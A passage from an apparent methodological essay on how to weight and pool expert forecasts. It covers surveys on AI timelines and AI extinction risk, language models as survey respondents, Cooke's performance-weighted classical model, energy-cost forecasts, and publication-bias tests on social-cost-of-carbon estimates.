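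He prefers the median but has very low confidence that it is an improvement. Both methods weight respondents equally, so the choice depends on how much influence a minority should have. A third option, the geometric mean of odds, gives extreme answers more influence. It combines 1% and 10% into 3.2%, and 0.1% and 10% into 1.0%, while the ordinary mean is above 5% in both cases. It fails on these data because many respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%, and those answers would determine the result regardless of the others.

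Adamczewski's most consequential choice was to combine the answers about tasks and occupations. The combined answers give a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Because 1,714 people had answered about tasks and 774 about occupations, counting every answer equally would have given tasks 69% of the weight. He resampled the answers about occupations so that each wording had half the weight.

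The 2073 date is a sensible compromise if the two questions describe one event, but it is a forecast of neither event if respondents understood them as different. Adamczewski argues on practical grounds that readers given two dates choose for themselves which to use. He checked 20 papers that cited the survey and found seven that gave at least one of the dates. Six reported only the earlier date, for tasks, one reported both, and none reported only the later date, for occupations.

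### The same people three years later

For the 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) contacted 2,652 authors from two major conferences, the same two that AI Impacts had used in 2016. They also wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016 and could match 49 of them to their earlier answers.

| Sample | 2016 forecast | 2019 forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
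| Whole samples | 2058 | 2060 | 2 years later |
| 49 repeat respondents | 2062 | 2076 | 14 years later |

Comparing the whole samples suggests that opinion was stable, but the repeat respondents' answers suggest a large move towards later dates. A change in the question may explain part of the difference. The new respondents in 2019 forecast when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker. The repeat respondents answered the 2016 question again, which defined HLMI more strictly. An easier milestone should come sooner, so the new sample's forecast of 2060 could conceal a shift to later dates.

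The 49 repeat participants are better evidence about change in one respect, because the people and the definition stayed the same. But the group is small, and its 14-year shift was not statistically significant. It may also be unrepresentative, since repeat participants were less likely to have studied in Asia than those who did not take part again (14% compared with 29%), and researchers educated in Asia tend to give earlier dates. The safest reading is that the survey neither establishes nor rules out a shift.

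The 2016 figure also depends on the method of analysis. AI Impacts gives it as 2061, but Zhang and colleagues got 2058 from the same answers by taking the median of the fitted curves' parameters instead of averaging the curves. That three-year difference is larger than the two-year difference they found between the samples.

The second survey shared 49 respondents with the first, and two of its researchers, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, had helped write the 2016 survey paper. Someone who pooled the two surveys would need to drop the 49 respondents' older answers and should hesitate to call the second survey an independent replication. Its estimate of risk did differ, however, with a median probability of 2% for an extremely bad outcome, compared with 5% in each of the AI Impacts rounds.

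### Pooling surveys of different populations

When two surveys differ greatly in both size and result, an analyst must choose between weighting respondents and weighting surveys. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed attendees, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers in AI safety and related work. Fifty-nine allowed their answers to be published. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34.1%. The 1,321 AI researchers who answered the general version of the AI Impacts question in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

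| Equal weight for each | Researchers' share | Safety leaders' share | Pooled mean | Average of the two medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent | 96% | 4% | 17.0% | 5.9% |
| Survey | 50% | 50% | 25.2% | 15.0% |

If every respondent has equal weight, the larger survey determines the result. The median of all 1,380 answers would be between 5% and 10%, because more than half of the researchers gave less than 10% and there are too few safety leaders to change that. Weighting the two surveys equally instead makes one safety leader count as much as 22 researchers.

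Choosing between the usual statistical models amounts to choosing how to weight the two surveys. A fixed-effect model, which assumes that all surveys measure the same quantity, weights each by its sampling precision and gives a pooled mean of 16.9%. A random-effects model, the default, also accounts for variance between the surveys, estimated at about 155 squared percentage points. The sampling variances are only 0.4 and 9.9, so the survey of 1,321 people gets 51% of the weight and the survey of 59 people gets 49%, for a pooled mean of 24.9%.

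The 5% median comes from researchers who had recently published at six AI venues and chose to reply in 2023. The 25% comes from people who attended a meeting about existential risk and agreed to share their answers. The pooled 17% still essentially reflects the researchers' views, while the pooled 25% represents a hypothetical population made up half of AI researchers and half of safety leaders. That average is useful only to someone who has decided, for reasons outside the data, that the two groups deserve equal influence.

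The surveys also differ in their questions and dates, which no set of weights can correct for. The summit's question had a deadline of 2100 and did not restrict the cause to AI, and one respondent mentioned nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The researchers' question was about AI and had no deadline. The surveys were also more than two years apart, a period of rapid progress in AI.

Selection probably still explains much of the gap, because people seldom devote their careers to a risk they consider negligible. One critic said the organisers had invited people partly for their agreement with one cluster of ideas and then given them memos by its leading proponents. An organiser replied that many participants had probably answered before reading the memos. Even if that is true, the choice of whom to invite had already determined whose views the survey would measure.

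*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people at an event at Harvard University, who answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts risk question. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40–60% range and their mean was 50.5%. The paper attributes the gap between these answers and researchers' answers partly to self-selection, but also to an added phrase in the question, the use of ranges instead of exact numbers, and the passage of time. Adding this self-selected audience as a third survey with equal weight would raise the pooled mean of expert forecasts by nine percentage points, from 25% to 34%.

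Weighting by respondent instead gives the most influence to whoever can afford the most invitations. AI Impacts paid respondents $50 each in 2023, and two grantmakers funded the project. A better procedure is to choose the population first, decide how much each group within it should count, and use the surveys only to estimate each group's opinion. The analyst still has to defend the weights, but they no longer depend on who ran more surveys or had a larger budget.

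### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Members of a forecasting panel, unlike respondents to an ordinary survey, may discuss the questions and revise their answers. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, ran a four-month tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams and wrote out their reasons, with prizes for persuasive ones (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*).

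| Group | Median probability that AI causes extinction by 2100 | Median date of "advanced AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 2060 |
| AI experts | 3% | 2046 |
| Experts on existential risk in general | 4.75% | Not given separately |

Grace and colleagues quote the risk figures, which differ by a factor of eight between superforecasters and AI experts. A pooled figure would depend mainly on how many of each the institute had recruited. Only nine AI experts gave a date for "advanced AI", defined as a system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and three other tests, and only five forecast when Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists.

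Wording also affected the superforecasters' answers. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, which the survey defined as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour or bring a comparably profound change. Yet the superforecasters' date for "advanced AI" was 2060. They may have regarded the tests as much easier than replacing human labour, but Hadshar also found signs of inconsistency. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, while about 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072.

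As participants discussed their forecasts during the tournament, the spread of predicted dates for advanced AI fell by 38% among superforecasters but rose by 35% among AI experts. Several teams cited the forecasts of Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky, whose estimates also appear in Epoch AI's collection. An analyst who added the tournament to that collection would therefore count some of Cotra and Karnofsky's influence twice.

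The organisers also showed participants seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI. Critics object that four of them were 5%, which could have anchored the answers by leading participants to adjust from that number instead of starting from their own evidence. The reply is that the superforecasters ended at 0.38%, less than a tenth of that figure, and so had little trouble departing from it.

The reply shows that the list did not dictate the result, but the list may still have influenced it. Someone who would otherwise have said 0.01% might have moved to 0.4% after seeing 5% four times. The AI experts' 3% is closer to 5%, which could reflect the list, their knowledge or the views they held when they joined. Separating these explanations would require a randomly chosen group that saw no earlier estimates. Without one, the tournament's figures cannot count as fully independent confirmation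 of the estimates on the list.

### The institute's newer panels

The institute has since started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which follows AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for three years. Because the panel consists of the same people each time, a change in the sample can't be mistaken for a change of opinion, as it could be when comparing 2016 with 2019. Each new wave therefore updates the opinions of the same forecasters and adds no new ones.

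An early LEAP result shows how easily a panel's answers can be misreported. LEAP asked its members what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI progress had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The average expert answered 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented this as the probability of rapid progress and later revised its report, according to the updates to *Introducing LEAP*. The two quantities can differ widely, because a person who is certain that progress will be slow might still expect a quarter of the panel to judge it rapid.

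In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the institute reported forecasts from April and May 2026 of when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by the end of the century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given a date 14 years later than the experts' for a different milestone, so analysts cannot reliably adjust one group's forecasts to match the other's by assuming that superforecasters expect AI later.

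Assuming the milestone will be reached makes these dates earlier than unconditional ones. Someone who gives the milestone an 80% chance of happening this century, and whose median date is 2050 if it does, gives it only a 40% chance of happening by 2050. Pooling these conditional dates with unconditional ones, such as the 2047 from AI Impacts, would mix two kinds of forecast even if the milestones were identical.

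Who is surveyed matters at least as much. The safety leaders surveyed two months earlier gave a median of 2033 for AI that could automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones. Different definitions explain some of the gap between 2033 and 2050. But the two groups had seen nearly the same evidence, so the gap isn't evidence that expert opinion changed between February and April.

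### Language models as respondents

How to count respondents is less clear when they are language models. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers the general AI Impacts risk question, word for word. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points for the models and 23 for the researchers.

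If the 241 answers were independent, the standard error of their mean would be only 0.3 percentage points. But the average developer accounted for about seven models, and successive versions from one company often share training data and methods. Models from different companies are also trained on much of the same public text, including the published survey. Kauk found that 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters, and concluded that the answers are unlikely to be independent.

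The number of respondents depends partly on what an analyst counts. Kauk asked each model five times at every available reasoning setting, received 3,220 valid answers, and then averaged the repeated runs. An analyst could report 3,220 answers, 241 models or 33 developers. If all 3,220 answers averaged about 10%, adding them to the researchers' answers would lower the mean from 16% to 12%. Counting each developer once would leave the mean at 16%.

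Even 33 is probably too many. In Kohli's experiment on a different task, the errors of nine language models had a mean correlation of 0.39. By the formula for the effective number of estimates, 241 models with that correlation would carry as much information as about 2.5 independent ones. The correlation for extinction risk is unknown, because nobody can measure the errors without knowing the correct answer.

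More expensive models gave higher risk estimates, rising from 7.0% for a typical model at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Newer models did not give higher estimates but agreed more closely, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points compared with 5.5 for older ones. Kauk considers whether capable models draw on some knowledge of their own abilities, but says that shared training data or similar alignment methods could also explain the convergence. If the models learned their 10% estimate partly from surveys of researchers, pooling the 241 models' estimates with those surveys would count the researchers' opinions more than once.

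## Forecasts with known outcomes: does weighting experts by accuracy help?

Author weighting corrects for how much people publish, so it cuts author A's share of the ten invented forecasts from 60% to 25% regardless of how accurate A has been. Performance weighting instead bases each expert's weight on how well they did on questions with known answers. The best-tested version comes from Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology, and analysts have used it for volcanic hazards, melting ice sheets, nuclear safety and food-borne disease.

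### Cooke's classical model

Cooke named his method the classical model because it resembles classical hypothesis testing. Experts answer questions that nobody can settle yet, such as how far the sea will rise, along with about ten *calibration questions* from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to these, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a median, a low value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

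*Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, an appendix to a paper by Cooke and two co-authors, explains how the analyst turns these answers into weights. The first score is *statistical accuracy*. An expert's three values divide the scale into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. If p₁ to p₄ are these expected shares, s₁ to s₄ are the shares observed and N is the number of questions, then

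mismatch = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)].

The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. The analyst calculates it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near zero means the expert's stated probabilities are very unlikely to be right.

The second score, *information*, is higher for experts who give narrower ranges. The analyst takes an overall interval wide enough to hold every expert's answers, plus a margin, and compares each expert's distribution with one spread evenly over it. If q₁ to q₄ are the fractions of the overall interval's length that fall in the expert's four intervals, the information score for one question is the sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ). The analyst averages this score over all the questions.

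An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but anyone whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off gets no weight. The pooled forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the pooled forecast the highest product of the two scores on the calibration questions.

Suppose three experts answer ten calibration questions on a scale from 0 to 100. Each always gives a median of 50, and half of the true answers are above 50, but the experts' ranges differ. The cut-off is 0.05.

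| Expert | 90% range | True answers inside | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–80 | 8 of 10 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.187 | 62% |
| 2 | 40–60 | 6 of 10 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.116 | 38% |
| 3 | 45–55 | 4 of 10 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0% |

Expert 3 is the most precise but gets no weight, because the truth fell outside the expert's stated range six times out of ten. The experts gave identical medians, so these weights depend only on how well each expert judged their own uncertainty. Neither score directly measures how close a median is to the truth.

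An expert's accuracy score on ten questions depends a lot on luck. In *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, Cooke (2013) considers an expert whose 90% ranges contain only 60% of the true answers. Over ten questions, that expert has a 14% chance of scoring higher on statistical accuracy than a perfectly calibrated colleague. Over five questions, the chance is 24%.

### Gains in 49 studies

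In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) analysed 49 studies conducted since 2006, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. Only 140 of the experts had a statistical accuracy of at least 0.05.

Cooke and his co-authors tested whether the differences in accuracy between experts were due to luck. For each panel, they randomly shuffled each question's answers among the experts 1,000 times and scored the scrambled panels. If the differences were luck, the real panel's average accuracy would exceed 95% of the scrambled averages in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. The evidence was stronger for unusually bad experts than for unusually good ones, which suggests that a track record is more useful for identifying whom to discount than for choosing a single best forecaster. They also estimate that in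 about a fifth of the panels the experts may not have differed in skill.

Performance weighting also improved the central forecasts. The simple average of the experts' medians had a typical error, measured as a geometric mean, 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted forecast. Performance weighting therefore reduced the error by 39%, although Cooke and colleagues call this a 65% improvement. Pooling the experts' whole distributions with *equal* weights already reduced the error by 32%. Performance weights reduced the remaining error by only about 12%, and even that may be too favourable, because Cooke and colleagues seem to have used the same questions to set the weights and to measure the errors.

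Performance weighting can also create the concentration that author weighting is meant to remove. In a study of how radioactive material disperses in the atmosphere, one of the eight experts received 77% of the weight and another received the remaining 23%. That panel was equivalent to 1.6 equally weighted people by the formula for the effective number of authors. The experts with no weight may still have given good answers, since the procedure also drops people whose views the remaining experts already represent. Readers should still be told that only two of the eight experts contributed to the weighted forecast.

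### Tests on questions not used for the weights

A fair test sets the weights using some questions and measures performance on others. Ideally, those others would be the questions of interest, but their answers seldom become known, so most tests split the calibration questions into a training set and a test set.

Early tests, which left out one question at a time, gave mixed results. According to *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017), Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which was not statistically significant. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies but none when they extended the test to 40.

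Cooke objects that leaving out one question biases the test against performance weights. Suppose two experts put a coin's chance of heads at 80% and 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they get equal weight and the pooled chance of heads is 50%. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the remaining tosses contain one more head than tails, so the first expert gets four times the second's weight and the pooled chance of the missing tail is only 32%. Leaving out a head favours the second expert in the same way, so the weights always shift towards the expert who gave the missing result the lower chance.

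The objection is sound for this example, but it also exposes a weakness in the weights. When Cooke removed one of the 23 calibration questions from the atmospheric study, the leading expert's weight ranged from 41% to 100%, depending on which question he removed. A weight that a single answer can change that much is based on little evidence.

Later tests held out more questions at a time.

| Test | Studies | Performance weights did better |
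|---|---|---|
| Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani: every possible split | 62 | 45 |
| Colson and Cooke: 80% of questions used for training | 33 | 26 |
| Cooke and colleagues: 80% of questions used for training | 49 | 42 |

The 49 studies in the last test include the 33 from the one before, so the second result does not independently confirm the first. Cooke and his co-authors calculate that 42 or more successes in 49 would occur by chance less than once in five million trials, but they treat the studies as independent. No expert took part in more than one study, but six studies evaluated grants for enrolling children in health insurance and four concerned antibiotic resistance in different European countries, so some may have used the same methods and asked similar questions. The three analyses also have authors in common. Cooke co-wrote two of them, and Mazzuchi worked on the other one and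 on the most recent.

Performance weights did better in these tests because they produced narrower ranges. On held-out questions, mean statistical accuracy was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, while a perfectly calibrated forecast would average about 0.5. Colson and Cooke consider this gap small because individual experts' scores often differ by a factor of ten thousand. But for a meta-analyst whose main worry is false precision, narrower ranges with slightly lower statistical accuracy are not a clear improvement. Equal weights scored well on statistical accuracy even though most individual experts were badly calibrated, because pooling people who are overconfident about different values produces a wide range.

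Eggstaff's team also found that the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted median in 74% of 75 million held-out predictions. These predictions come from reusing a few hundred questions in every possible combination, so the effective number is far smaller. Still, the result suggests that the gain in accuracy extends to questions that weren't used to set the weights.

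### Errors that experts share

The classical model scores each expert separately, so two experts with the same good record and the same blind spot both get full weight. Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, examined every study in Cooke's earlier database. Correlations between different experts were more common than correlations between one expert's answers to different questions. In studies where different experts' judgements were correlated, methods that accounted for this gave better forecasts.

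Cooke and his co-authors cite Wilson's research as showing that very few experts have large error correlations. That finding concerns one person's errors on different questions, so different experts' errors may still be correlated. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) recorded where the true answer fell in each expert's distribution, for 698 experts on 40 panels. These positions had a mean correlation of 0.39 between pairs of experts but only 0.06 between pairs of questions, so an expert who guessed higher than colleagues on one question was hardly more likely to do so on another.

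The average panel had about 17 experts. If their errors correlate at 0.39, they carry as much information as 2.3 independent experts. The conversion is rough because Cooke measured positions within distributions, not the errors themselves.

The low correlation between questions probably doesn't carry over to long-range forecasts. Calibration questions in one panel concern separate facts, so an expert can be too high on one and too low on the next. An author's dates for human-level AI, automated research and the end of most jobs all depend on one view of how fast AI will improve. If that view is wrong, all the dates are likely to be wrong in the same direction. A forecaster of events in 2060 also has few chances to correct a mistaken belief, unlike experts who regularly see results in their field. An analyst should therefore expect correlations within authors to be higher than Wilson found,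 and should not assume that correlations between authors are lower without specific evidence.

Calibration answers can also help identify groups of similar experts. Hartley and French (2021), in *Bayesian Modelling of Dependence Between Experts*, group people who answer calibration questions alike, correct each person's habitual bias, and combine the groups in a hierarchical model. Their method gave similar medians to the classical model but wider ranges, with higher statistical accuracy and lower information. For forecasts, such groups could supplement co-author networks, since two people may think alike without having written together.

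### Averaging numbers or pooling distributions

In one panel, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but when Cooke and his co-authors pooled the experts' probability distributions with equal weights, the median of the pooled distribution was close to 200. An expert with a high median and a very wide range raises the average of medians as much as a confident expert with the same median would. In a pool, that expert's probability is spread thinly over many values and has little effect on the pooled median.

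Averaging the ends of the experts' ranges causes a different problem. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Pooling the distributions keeps both possibilities. AI Impacts does this when it averages its respondents' probability curves year by year.

In a 2025 analysis, Cooke found that larger panels tended to have larger errors when he averaged the experts' medians, although the relation was weak. He attributes this to *fat tails*, meaning that extreme errors are common enough to keep the average from stabilizing as forecasts are added. Suppose each of 20 experts independently has a 5% chance of being a thousand times too high and is otherwise exactly right. There is a 64% chance that at least one of them is wrong, which would make their average at least 50 times too high, but the median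 of their forecasts would almost always be right.

Larger panels answered different questions from smaller ones, so the comparison does not show that adding an expert to a given panel makes its forecast worse. Within each panel, the averaged forecast was never worse than the average expert. Cooke's error measure divides by the true answer, so it becomes very large when that answer is close to zero. In the 49 studies, the mean error was 1,472 times the true value for averaged medians, 3.8 times for equally weighted distributions and 2.2 times for performance-weighted ones. Measured by the geometric means given earlier, the benefit of pooling distributions was about a third, so a few extreme cases must account for most of the difference between 1,472 and 3.8.

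The practical advice does not depend on the size of that difference. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, recommends combining probability distributions instead of single numbers. He finds that more experts and more diverse panels improve statistical accuracy when the experts give distributions. Most published AI predictions are single dates, so a compiler would have to ask their authors for distributions to follow this advice. The predicted dates also have a fat tail, because a few people say the year 3000 or never.

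### Energy technology costs

Weights cannot correct an error that every expert makes in the same direction. If every forecast of a cost is too high, any average with positive weights is also too high. Forecasts of energy costs provide a test, because researchers surveyed experts about several technologies whose actual costs are now known.

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared expert surveys with two simple statistical models for six technologies. One model extrapolates the past fall in cost over time, and the other relates cost to how much of the technology has been deployed. They checked forecasts made as of various past years against costs in 2019. The models' medians were closer to the actual costs than the experts' medians, and the models' ranges included those costs more often. The experts'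 ranges for 2030 were also generally narrower than the models'.

Nearly all the expert and model forecasts underestimated progress. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was structural change in the energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces. Giving each survey team equal weight would have kept the largest team from dominating but could not have removed an error the teams shared. The models that did better used a different method from the experts, so adding them to the pool would have helped more than reweighting the experts.

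The test covers one period and related technologies, as one of the researchers acknowledges in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. A policy that made solar panels cheaper may also have made wind turbines cheaper, so the six technologies provide fewer than six independent tests.

Asking experts a different question may help more than changing their weights, because they could judge a technology's components more reliably than its future price. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts how complex a technology's components are and how much customisation they need. They used data on comparable technologies to convert these ratings into rates of cost reduction. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, 83–100% of the projected cost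 range overlapped with actual costs.

### Scoring forecasts about AI

Analysts can score AI forecasts once their deadlines have passed. Examples include forecasts of whether a system will reach a given benchmark score by December, or how much computing power the largest training run will use next year. Cooke's method requires probability ranges from every author on the same set of questions. Published predictions rarely provide these, because each author chooses which questions to answer. A panel that asks all its members the same short-term questions avoids this problem.

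Long-range forecasts can also be scored, but at first only those that predict early dates. Fifteen of the 95 predictions of human-level AI that Armstrong and Sotala analysed had already failed by 2012. A prediction of 2090 could not have failed by then unless such AI had already arrived. Giving less weight to authors with failed predictions would therefore make the average date later, even if authors who predicted later dates were no better informed.

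Full probability curves avoid some of this bias, but each deadline provides little evidence about which forecaster is more accurate. Suppose one forecaster gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by a certain year, another gave 10%, and the year passes without it. The first had given this outcome a probability of 70% and the second 90%. If they began with equal weight, updating in proportion to those probabilities would give the first 44% of the weight and the second 56%.

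Asking more short-range questions adds less information than the same number of unrelated questions would, because the outcomes are related. If AI improves faster than expected, it will probably beat expectations on coding, mathematics and science together. Twenty questions whose errors correlate at 0.5 carry as much information as 1.9 independent questions. Cooke's accuracy score assumes that the questions are independent, so it could count one mistaken belief about the speed of progress as twenty separate failures.

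The choice of score also matters. Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Cooke objects that it can favour a forecaster whose probabilities are wrong. In his example, one expert's forecasts of rain are perfectly calibrated. Another expert uses the same probabilities, but it never rains when they are below 50% and always rains when they are above. The second expert is poorly calibrated but gets the better score. That expert knows more about tomorrow's weather, which may be what matters for a short-range question. For a date decades away, a forecaster's ability to judge their own uncertainty matters more, and the Brier score alone doesn't measure it.

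Good general forecasters don't clearly outperform specialists either. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) found surprisingly few studies that compared the two groups. In the best study, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally. In an unpublished extension of another, forecasters had an advantage of about 3%. The reviewers suspect that expertise may be more valuable in complex fields such as machine learning, but they had little data to test this. One of the comparisons included only forecasts made within the four months before the outcome.

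A forecast for 2060 depends on judgments that short-range forecasts hardly test, such as whether current methods will keep improving, whether investment will continue and how quickly businesses will adopt new systems. Two people who extrapolate current trends may predict next year's benchmark scores equally well, even if one expects the trends to continue and lead to human-level AI in 2035, while the other expects them to stall and delay it until 2075. Performance weighting would then give them equal weight and produce an average date of 2055, which neither expects.

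## How samples of AI forecasts differ from samples of economic estimates

Performance weighting works only where outcomes are known soon enough to score the forecasts. Statisticians developed most of the other corrections for experiments and regressions, in which each result comes from a sample of data. Estimates of the social cost of carbon and forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive don't come from samples in that sense.

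### Three kinds of number

A regression uses data to measure how one quantity changes with another, such as test scores with class size. An economic model calculates a result from assumptions its author chooses. A personal judgement about AI may draw on data and models, but people combine them in their heads and often report only the answer.

| | Regression estimate | Output of an economic model | Personal judgement about AI |
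|---|---|---|---|
| One data point | A relation measured in one data set | The result of one set of assumptions | One person's date or probability |
| Number per study | Often several; 8.5 on average in the studies of public capital | 28 on average in Tol's database | One in an interview, thousands in a large survey |
| Standard error | Usually reported | Often missing; otherwise reflects assumed ranges | None for one person's answer; a survey average has one |
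| Main source of dependence | Overlapping data | Shared models and assumptions | Shared evidence and beliefs, or the same person |
| Will anyone observe the answer? | Not directly, but new data can test it | No | A date, if the event happens; a probability, no |

Forecast dates for AI milestones are easier to check than estimates of the social cost of carbon, because those estimates compare a future with an extra tonne of emissions to a future without it, and only one of the two will happen.

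Dependence is easier to trace in model outputs, because papers usually state their assumptions. Tol found that the rates of time preference in the carbon literature cluster at 0%, 1%, 1.5% and 3%, while the rates experts recommend in surveys are more spread out. In his regression, raising the rate by one percentage point lowers the social cost of carbon by $66/tC at the median and by $329/tC at the 95th percentile. An analyst can therefore replace an assumption that many papers share, even though, as Tol notes, meta-analysis cannot show whether the assumption was justified. The same is possible for AI forecasts from explicit models, but not for forecasts that give only a year, such as 2035.

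### Tests for missing results

Precision weighting, which sets weights by variance, needs standard errors. Tests for publication bias usually need them too. A *funnel plot* shows each estimate on the horizontal axis and its precision, 1 divided by the standard error, on the vertical axis. Precise estimates should lie close together at the top, and imprecise ones should spread evenly to both sides below. A gap on one side suggests that researchers or journals have held back results. Analysts test for a gap by fitting

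estimate = corrected mean + b × standard error.

If no estimates are missing, b should be near zero. It should be near 2 if researchers reported only positive estimates whose 95% confidence intervals exclude zero.

In *Selective Reporting and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2015), Havranek, Irsova and colleagues applied this test to model outputs. Of their 809 estimates from 101 studies, only 267 came with a measure of uncertainty. Most of the intervals extended further above the estimate than below it, so the team approximated the standard error from the lower end. The 267 estimates averaged $411 per tonne of carbon before correction.

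| Version of the test | b | Corrected mean ($/tC) |
|---|---|---|
| Every estimate equal | 1.7 | 134 |
| Comparisons within studies only | 1.9 | 104 |
| Every study equal | 1.2 | 63 |
| Weighted by precision | 2.5 | 10 |
| Multilevel model | 1.8 | −19 |

Havranek and colleagues concluded that selective reporting had exaggerated the average at least threefold. But only the first corrected mean differs significantly from zero, and changing only the weights lowers it from $134 to $10.

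To use more of the data, they also took the median estimate from each of 68 studies and inferred its standard error from the spread of that study's estimates. This gave a corrected mean of $21 to $61/tC, although such a spread is a weak substitute for a standard error.

### Tol's objection

Tol objects that estimates of the social cost of carbon are not regression results, so these tests do not suit them. Havranek and colleagues acknowledge that the methods were designed for regressions and treat their own standard errors as approximations.

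The objection matters because a model can produce a lopsided funnel without any selection. Suppose a model gives $100/tC with a lower bound of $20, and its author then doubles the assumed damage. The results become $200 and $40, and the approximate standard error rises from 41 to 82. This makes b about 2.4 and the corrected mean zero, even though the author reported every result. Some models also rule out negative results by design. Havranek and colleagues re-ran five of their tests without the best-known of these models, Nordhaus's DICE and its regional version, and four still indicated selection.

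The best evidence offered for selection is that the relation between estimates and standard errors was much stronger in peer-reviewed studies than in unpublished ones. Proportional scaling should affect both kinds of study. The literature may well contain some selection, but the test can't reliably measure how much selection raises the average.

Tol used citations instead of standard errors. He found no significant relation between a paper's estimate and the estimates in the papers it cited, but estimates tended to be higher when earlier, uncited papers had higher estimates. Tol inferred that authors prefer to cite low estimates, which makes their own high ones look new. His evidence on publication bias is less clear. He found little sign that journals or countries consistently select particular assumptions, yet he concluded that publication bias exists because some journals publish higher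 estimates.

A citation test could work for written AI forecasts, which often name the forecasts they build on, but not for a date given in an interview.

### Standard errors that researchers can influence

Reported precision can mislead even when the estimates come from regressions. *Spurious precision in meta-analysis of observational research* (Irsova, Bom and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a study that follows pupils over several years. Researchers can cluster the standard errors by teacher, class, school, child or year, and each choice gives a different precision. If researchers reach statistical significance by shrinking their standard errors, the unweighted mean of their estimates can still be right, but the precision-weighted mean will be biased. In some of the paper's simulations and applications, the unweighted mean did better than widely used corrections.

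MAIVE predicts each study's variance from 1 divided by its sample size and uses the prediction in place of the reported variance, because researchers can adjust a standard error more easily than they can collect more data. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) applies MAIVE to a literature where many estimates come from observational or administrative data, so their sample sizes were largely fixed in advance.

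Model outputs and AI forecasts have no comparable sample size. An economist can choose how many simulations to run, and Tol mentions a paper with 100,000 simulations for each of three models. The number of respondents in an AI survey depends on recruitment and budget, and is a weak indicator of how much the respondents know.

### Why precision weights favour early AI dates

If an analyst asked forecasters for ranges and treated the widths as standard errors, overconfident forecasters would get too much weight. A forecaster who claims a typical error of 5 years would get 16 times the weight of one who claims 20 years. The method would also favour early dates, because the range of someone who expects AI soon can't extend many years before their central estimate.

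Suppose two people make forecasts at the end of 2026. One gives a median of 2030 and a 5% chance of arrival by the end of 2027. The other gives a median of 2066 and a 5% chance by the end of 2036. In whole years from 2026, the first forecast has a median 4 years away and a lower bound (the 5% date) 1 year away. The second has a median 40 years away and a lower bound 10 years away.

Standard errors based on the lower bounds are 1.8 and 18 years, so the first forecast gets 100 times the weight of the second. The weighted average is 2030, compared with a simple average of 2048. The funnel regression does even worse, because it extends a line through the two forecasts to a standard error of zero, which gives a corrected date of 2026.

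Funnel tests are also poorly suited to AI forecasts, because nobody withholds a forecast when its confidence interval includes zero. The selection is instead in who makes public predictions. Comparing public predictions with survey answers, as AI Impacts did, is a better check.

### Revisions and replications

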